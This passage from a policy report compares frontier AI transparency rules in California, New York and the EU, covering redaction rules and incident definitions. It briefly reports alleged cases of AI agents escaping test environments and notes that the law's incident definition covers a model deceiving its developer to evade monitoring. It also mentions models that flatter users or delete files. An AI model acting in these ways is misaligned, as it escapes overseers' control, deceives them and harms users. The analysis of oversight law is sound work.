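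| For the public | Safety framework and a transparency report for each new model | Nearly the same as California | Summary of the model report, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| For the authorities | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | Incident reports and other filings | Full model report and incident reports |
| Time limit for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

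SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the report must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can include all of this in a system card.

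These requirements are much weaker than the standard Fernhill met in its second statement. A large developer has to summarise its results, but the law doesn't mention sample sizes, margins of error, the exact version the developer tested or what it left untested. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company could therefore comply without telling anyone that its model flatters users or deletes their files.

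The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer therefore can't avoid the duty by declaring that a model isn't at the frontier, as OpenAI said of GPT-4.1. But a developer that learns to train more efficiently could build a dangerous model below that threshold. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition. The duty also covers only new or modified models, so if a product like GPT-5.4 Pro changes only the software around the weights, the developer can argue that it doesn't owe a new report.

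New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* (2026) confirms that its duties start in January. The original version didn't require a transparency report, but legislators added a requirement modelled on California's, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The biggest remaining difference is the deadline for disclosing an incident, which Pozza, Scott and White note is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

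Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two. All three could be short-lived. In September, US senators were negotiating a draft bill that would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

The EU Code asks for the most detail. A company's model report must describe the model and how it behaves, explain how the company tested it, and justify the decision to accept the model's risks. The report must also include any reports from outside evaluators and at least five examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, chosen at random so that the company can't pick only flattering ones. But the full report goes to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary, from which the company may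 remove sensitive information.

### Reasons to withhold detail

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. OpenAI would have helped attackers if it had named the browser and operating system that Astra broke into before their makers had fixed the flaws. Publishing a working jailbreak also helps attackers. Publishing test questions lets later models train on them, which ruins the test. A company may also want to protect training methods that were expensive to develop.

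Security and trade secrets don't justify leaving out the number of test items, the uncertainty interval around a rate or the version of the model. Those details don't help anyone build a weapon or copy a product, and readers need them to judge nearly every claim in a model card. When a company must withhold something important, it can at least describe what is missing. California's SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but the developer must describe the nature of the redactions and justify them as far as those concerns permit. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so investigators can check it if a redaction later looks suspicious.

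A company can also show the private evidence to an outside evaluator, as Anthropic did with METR, so that the public doesn't have to trust only the company selling the model.

Confidential reporting to the state gives the public much less information. Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first annual summary, which must be anonymised, isn't due until January 2027. The summary will leave out many serious failures because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. If no one is killed or injured, an incident generally counts only when the model deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring, the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

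California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how much can fall outside these categories. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) also alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment.

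These are allegations, and the two counts might not use the same definition of an incident. If they do, the public account left out about two-thirds of the cases. OpenAI may have had good security reasons for withholding details of some cases, but it is hard to think of one for withholding the total.

The state brought the case under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception is important because a precise claim is much easier to prove wrong than a vague one. Without it, Fernhill's lawyers would have a good reason to prefer the first version of its warning, since a court could test "1 in 10,000 tasks" against the evidence but could hardly test "occasionally".
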